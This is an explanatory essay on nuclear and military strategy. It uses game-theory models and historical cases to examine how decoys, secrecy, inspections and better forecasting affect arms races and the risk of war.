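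The public is unlikely to see such trials. Press thinks nobody outside a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the present balance precisely, and even Russia and China are probably unsure how safe their forces are. A country that could find every enemy launcher would want to keep this secret so that the enemy didn't change its habits. Outsiders can more easily see what forces states build, though the reasons are hard to determine. China accepted a vulnerable arsenal for years but has begun to build one that could survive an attack. Press connects this change with China's growing power and ambitions, though it might be a response to better sensors.

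Even in good trials, the average result alone could be misleading. Suppose searchers look for 20 launchers in each of ten exercises and find 18 every time. In another ten exercises, they find all 20 nine times and none the tenth time. The average is 18 in both series, but a disarming strike would have failed every time in the first and could have succeeded nine times out of ten in the second.

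## How prediction and deception change the demand for weapons

A country worried about losing its launchers can buy more of them, or it can build decoys to draw an attacker's warheads. Decoys cost less than launchers, and for the attacker, a program that can tell the two apart may cost less than hundreds of extra warheads. Prediction and deception might therefore let both sides buy fewer weapons, but only if neither side's purchases lead the other to buy more.

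### Twenty launchers and two hundred decoys

Suppose a country has 20 launchers and 200 decoys. An attacker can see all 220 objects and uses a classifier, a program that sorts launchers from decoys, to choose her aimpoints, the places where she will send warheads. The classifier correctly flags 95% of the launchers, or 19. If it also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers, or 20, she has 39 aimpoints. If it can't tell the decoys from launchers, it flags 95% of the decoys too, or 190, and she has 209 aimpoints.

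She misses one launcher on average in both cases, but she needs 170 more warheads in the second. If a warhead costs $10 million (all the prices here are hypothetical), a sensor that exposes the decoys is worth up to $1.7 billion to her.

The owner compares what a decoy costs him with what it costs the attacker. If her classifier flags a decoy as a real target with probability f, that decoy costs her $10 million × f in warheads on average. A $2 million decoy costs her more than it costs him only if f is above 20%. If f is 10%, he should stop buying decoys or make better ones. Suppose that doubling the price to $4 million raises f from 10% to 95%. His 200 decoys then cost him $400 million more, and she needs another $1.7 billion of warheads.

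She may not be able to afford them. If she has only 39 warheads and the decoys pass as real, she destroys between three and four launchers on average, and more than 16 survive. Without decoys, he would need about 55 launchers for as many to survive. The $800 million he spends on decoys therefore replaces 35 launchers, which would cost $1.75 billion at $50 million each.

So far, sensors have replaced warheads and decoys have replaced launchers. But suppose her classifier can recognise the decoys, and he wants an average of five launchers to survive instead of one. If he can't improve the decoys, he needs 100 launchers, 80 more than before, and she needs 115 warheads to attack everything her classifier flags. Her better classifier had reduced the number of warheads she needed by 170, but his additional launchers increase it by 76.

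She also needs more warheads if she wants to be surer of finding every launcher. She could set the classifier to flag anything slightly suspicious, so that it flags 99% of the launchers but also 40% of the decoys. Her chance of finding all 20 launchers would rise from 36% to 82%, but she would have about 100 aimpoints instead of 39.

### Richardson's arms race

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied how such reactions build on each other. In a simple version of his model, x is the quantity of arms one country wants and y is the quantity its rival wants:

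x = a + ky
y = b + lx

Here a and b are what each would want if the other had no arms, and k and l measure how strongly each reacts to the other's arms. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (a + kb) / (1 − kl).

If a, b, k and l are all positive, there is a positive balance only when kl is below 1. The balance is then stable, because if one country buys an extra weapon, its rival's reaction makes the first country want less than one more, and each further round of reactions is smaller than the last. If kl is 1 or more, each round of purchases leads to another at least as large, and the countries never stop buying. With a and b both 20, the countries settle at 40 weapons each if k and l are both 0.5, and at 200 each if they are both 0.9, but they never settle if k and l are both 1.1. One country can react very strongly without causing a runaway race if the other reacts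 weakly enough.

The attacker in the launcher example wants one warhead for each aimpoint, so x = 20 + 0.95y, where x is the number of warheads and y is the number of launchers. Suppose the owner fears that every warhead might hit a launcher, so he wants 10 more launchers than she has warheads, or y = 10 + x. They settle at 590 warheads and 600 launchers.

Suppose her classifier improves. If it wrongly flags only 1% of decoys rather than 10%, both arsenals shrink, settling at 230 warheads and 240 launchers. If it instead flags 99% of launchers rather than 95%, both become five times larger, settling at 2,990 warheads and 3,000 launchers.

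These totals depend on the owner keeping to his rule, and a government that could foresee the results of such a rule would probably look for another one. The main weakness of Richardson's model is that its countries react to each other without thinking ahead.

The same equations describe prediction as an arms race, a comparison Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson drew in their reply to Scriven. Let x be the number of steps of calculation a predictor needs to forecast what an avoider will do, and y the number the avoider needs to copy that forecast and defy it. Both can finish only if kl is below 1, but kl is above 1 if following a calculation takes more steps than the calculation itself. The Compatibility Premise, which Lewis and Richardson reject, corresponds to the existence of armament levels that would satisfy both countries. If they are right, two sides that keep trying to out-calculate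 each other will stop only when one runs out of time or money.

### Why hidden arms can lead to war

An arms race is expensive, but it doesn't have to end in war. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational governments ever fight, since they could agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose two countries are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs A and B c and d, as shares of what is at stake, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c and p + d. Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the countries can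 divide what they are disputing.

The range of acceptable splits can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 gives both that much. But rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon argues that the disagreement persists because each government has private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

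For example, suppose war would cost A $20 and B either $10 or $40, and only B knows which. A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. B will accept a demand of up to $60 if its cost is low and up to $90 if its cost is high. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B's cost is low, demanding $90 earns A an average of

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = $72,

while demanding $60 earns a certain $60. A therefore demands $90 and accepts a 30% risk of war. If A could forecast B's cost perfectly, there would be no war, and A would average $81.

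A can't learn B's cost by asking, because B would say it was low whether or not that was true. Fearon shows that a costless announcement doesn't change A's demand in any equilibrium where A doesn't randomise. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined country would find too expensive, such as mobilising troops or building weapons. A country may therefore buy weapons partly to make its intentions believable, and doing so can increase the risk of war.

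Better forecasts by A can also hurt B. If A thinks B's cost is low with probability 60%, A demands only $60, and B keeps $40 whatever its cost. If A learns that B's cost is high, B keeps only $10. A weak country therefore has reason to hide its cost from a good forecaster even when doing so creates no risk of war.

Fearon finds evidence of both bluffing and concealment. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia by Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warnings had little effect. Germany also concealed how strongly it supported Austria's plans, to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may not have realised until late in the crisis that it needed to warn Germany more firmly.

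Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians refused to make real concessions because they thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. Japan could not correct this mistake just by praising its own army.

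Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, replies that soldiers and leaders have found many easy ways to prove what their forces can do. If Japan could have done so, its silence needs another explanation, such as the advantage of fighting an enemy that underestimated it. Fearon also allows for this kind of concealment, though he wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory.

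### Arming unpredictably

Fearon's argument starts with governments that already have secrets, but Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that governments may create the secrets themselves. In their models, two countries start with no private information, invest in military strength and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the result depends on their strength. In a large class of such models, countries have reason to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

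In a simplified case, suppose a country can arm secretly, and its rival is certain that it has 100 tanks and offers it just enough to prevent a war. The country does better to build only 50, accept the same offer and save the money. But if the rival is certain that it has 50 and offers less, the country may do better to build 100 and fight. Whichever number the rival expects, the country may gain by building the other, just as a player in matching pennies gains by showing the side the opponent doesn't expect. The country therefore arms unpredictably, and its rival has to make an offer without knowing how many tanks it has.

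Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. If they are right, countries create uncertainty about their own strength on purpose, so when one learns to forecast its rival's strength, the rival may respond by arming differently or hiding its arms better.

### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Secrecy can also reduce the demand for weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small one that may be trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The small power first decides whether to invest in weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to allow inspections, which are cheap and always accurate. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

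The small power doesn't know whether it faces a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always attacks, or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks a country she knows is unarmed, but not one she believes is armed and sane. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. A sane leader who has weapons may be afraid to reveal them, because doing so might make him look crazy.

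Suppose there is a 50% chance that the big power's leader is a dove, a 40% chance that he is an opportunist and a 10% chance that he is a hawk. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 4 if it is attacked while armed. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed country faces a 50% chance of attack and an average loss of 5. Only a hawk would attack an armed country, so its average loss is 0.4, and weapons are worth 4.6. If nobody can see whether the country is armed, weapons don't change its chance of being attacked and only reduce the damage from an attack by 6. That chance is at most 50%, so weapons are worth at most 3. If a weapons programme costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time, a sane leader would invest in it with inspections but not without them.

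Inspections encourage arming here because the big power can't promise not to attack a country that inspectors find unarmed. Forgoing inspections partly serves as that promise. Baliga and Sjöström find that, for some weapon costs, ambiguity makes both countries better off. If weapons are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from allowing ambiguity.

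The big power's leaders also disagree about inspections. Hawks and doves already know what they will do, so they prefer whatever makes the small power least likely to arm. Opportunists want to know whether it is safe to attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, so that message may come from a hawk who is about to attack.

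The main example is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove other countries' doubts, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in 2003. This shows how badly such a policy can fail, but it doesn't refute the model, in which ambiguity can benefit the big power while leading to mistakes that hurt the small one.

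Iraq also had more than one audience. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a country with one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be growing strong. Whether ambiguity about its strength can protect the country from both depends on how aggressive the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

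### A strong side that looks weak

A strong country may want its enemy to think it is weak. In autumn 1950, as American-led United Nations forces advanced through North Korea, China threatened to intervene but made few visible preparations. In late November the American command, which had more than 440,000 UN troops, thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had actually moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They marched over mountain roads with orders to hide by day and to stay still if an aircraft appeared. Their counterattack defeated the UN offensive.

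If China wanted to stop the advance without a battle, it should have shown these troops. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains the secrecy with a model in which a strong side wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if the bargaining fails. One side, which may be strong or weak, makes a demand that its opponent accepts or rejects. If the opponent rejects it, the two go to war, but the opponent first decides whether to buy extra forces. These are worth the cost only if the first side is strong, so the opponent buys them only if it thinks this is likely enough.

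Suppose they are dividing 100. Extra forces would cost her 10, and a war costs each side another 2. His chances of winning are:

| | She doesn't prepare | She prepares |
|---|---|---|
| He is strong | 70% | 50% |
| He is weak | 30% | 25% |

She should prepare if she thinks the chance that he is strong is above one in three. Suppose that chance is one in two before he makes his demand. Then there are equilibria in which he demands about 45 if he is weak, and if he is strong he demands 62 half the time and 45 the other half. After a demand of 45, the chance that he is strong is exactly one in three, so she doesn't prepare.

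The strong side risks his opponent accepting when he demands only 45. If she refuses, he fights an unprepared enemy, which is worth 68 to him. He is willing to demand so little only because she sometimes refuses.

He feigns weakness less often when surprise is more valuable. If his chance of winning against an unprepared enemy rises from 70% to 80%, the probability that he feigns weakness falls from one half to one quarter. She has more to lose by being unprepared, so a smaller chance that he is strong is enough to make her prepare, and this limits how often he can deceive her.

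If Slantchev is right, a forecaster shouldn't treat the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness. The Korean case supports this only if China would have preferred to stop the advance without fighting. Some historians think China was eager to fight, which would by itself explain its secrecy, but Slantchev disagrees.

### Conceal or reveal

Hidden forces can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet told anyone. A real government may have good reason to keep a new weapon secret, because an enemy who learns of it can develop a defence.

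Suppose a secret weapon raises a country's chance of winning a war over $100 from 50% to 70%. If the country reveals the weapon, its rival can take countermeasures that reduce the chance of winning to 60%. The weapon is worth $20 in a war and nothing in peacetime bargaining if it stays secret, but $10 in either if the country reveals it. The country should therefore reveal the weapon if the chance of war is below 50%. If countermeasures would reduce the chance of winning to 51%, the country should reveal it only if the chance of war is below 5%.

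Green and Long make roughly this argument in *Conceal or Reveal?* They think earlier writers paid too much attention to crises and wars, when secrecy matters most. They find that a state in a long peacetime competition is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could develop a substitute and doubts that its rival could counter it. Their evidence comes from American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. As the technology changed, leaders on both sides had to reconsider what to show and what to hide. Soviet submarines first patrolled near the American coast because their missiles had short ranges. As Soviet missiles and Western tracking improved, the submarines stayed in protected waters near home.

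Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a navy can show what a weapon can do without showing how it works. He adds that crews who never practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. American warships looked weaker than Soviet ones despite having more advanced missiles, because they kept those missiles inside the hull while Soviet ships carried their missiles and guns on deck.

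Too much secrecy can lead a rival to start a war it expects to win. RAND, an American research organisation, warned that the better the United States hid its key capabilities, the more the Soviet Union might overrate its own chances. A government can also reveal a weapon to make a rival spend money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken recommends considering this and studies American bombers such as the B-1 and B-2 as examples of disclosure. A rival that sees only part of a new capability may buy expensive defences against something it doesn't fully understand, so disclosure can increase the demand for weapons as well as deter their use.

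### Why inspection is hard to accept

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Two countries that want to avoid this spending could agree to limit their arms and inspect each other. The paper argues that such agreements are rare because inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

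In their model, one country can secretly try to arm and the other monitors it. Let λ be the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the probability that the monitor catches an attempt that has failed so far. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, an agreement can prevent cheating if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, G is what the other country gains from new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying to get them. The left side is the reward the country can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

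If λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 20, the monitor needs an 11% chance of catching each failed attempt, which spies and satellites might provide. If S is 5 instead, the monitor needs a 78% chance, which probably requires inspectors. But if inspectors have to visit most of a country's bases, they may learn where most of its launchers are and how their crews behave. An agreement can then fail because any inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating would also make an attack too tempting. Coe and Vaynman found that their main results hold when both countries can arm.

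The danger depends on what the inspectors see. Visiting a silo that satellites have already located gives an attacker little new information, but repeated visits to mobile launchers could reveal their crews' habits.

Coe and Vaynman support their argument with evidence from three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered arms that each could monitor from outside.

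A government that wants to keep arming can use spying as an excuse to refuse inspection, so refusals alone are weak evidence that governments fear being spied on. Iraq is better evidence, because it obstructed inspectors even though it had no banned weapons left to hide. The naval agreement also supports Coe and Vaynman's argument, because it shows that governments were willing to limit arms when they didn't need inspectors. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military build-up over the past two centuries, but fear of inspection didn't necessarily cause all of it.

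Baliga and Sjöström also use Iraq as an example, but in their model inspectors reveal only whether the country is armed, and even that may invite an attack. Coe and Vaynman see a greater danger in everything else that inspectors learn. An inspection that proved compliance and revealed nothing more would solve Coe and Vaynman's problem but not Baliga and Sjöström's.

### Whether better forecasts make war less likely

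The case for better forecasts is that they prevent mistakes. In the example with B's hidden cost, a perfect forecast reduced the chance of war from 30% to zero. If the Russian government had known Japan's real strength in 1904, it might have offered Japan more. If the American government had known how many Chinese troops were in Korea, it would probably have stopped its advance or prepared for an attack.

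But misjudgment may not cause as many wars as these examples suggest. Fey and Ramsay studied models in which either side can start a war alone. They found that mutual optimism is never necessary for war and sometimes not enough to cause it. War can begin in these models even when both sides are pessimistic about winning. *War Is in the Error Term* makes a related point about Fearon's explanation. Governments facing uncertainty sometimes stay at peace, so researchers can't predict from uncertainty alone which disputes will end in war.

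Uncertainty may prevent some wars. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who found that states tend to avoid war when its outcome is uncertain, especially when other countries might become involved. Better forecasts could remove a reason for caution, at least for the side expected to win.

Forecasts can also change what a war would be worth. Suppose two countries are again dividing $100, a war costs each $20, and whichever strikes first wins with probability 60%. Each expects $40 from striking first, so a split that gives each at least $40 can keep the peace. Now suppose both learn to predict where the other's weapons will be, and the first to strike wins with probability 75%. Each then expects $55 from striking first, and no split of $100 gives both that much. To make a peaceful split possible again, they would have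 to make their weapons harder to find or destroy. Sharing more information wouldn't help, because neither has misjudged anything.

The effect of better forecasting therefore depends on what a country forecasts. If it learns how much its rival would concede to avoid a war, it can avoid demanding too much. If it learns where its rival's launchers will be tomorrow, it has more reason to strike first, and the rival has more reason to buy decoys, build more launchers or strike first itself. The same satellites and intercepted messages may provide both kinds of information, so the rival can't easily reveal one while hiding the other.
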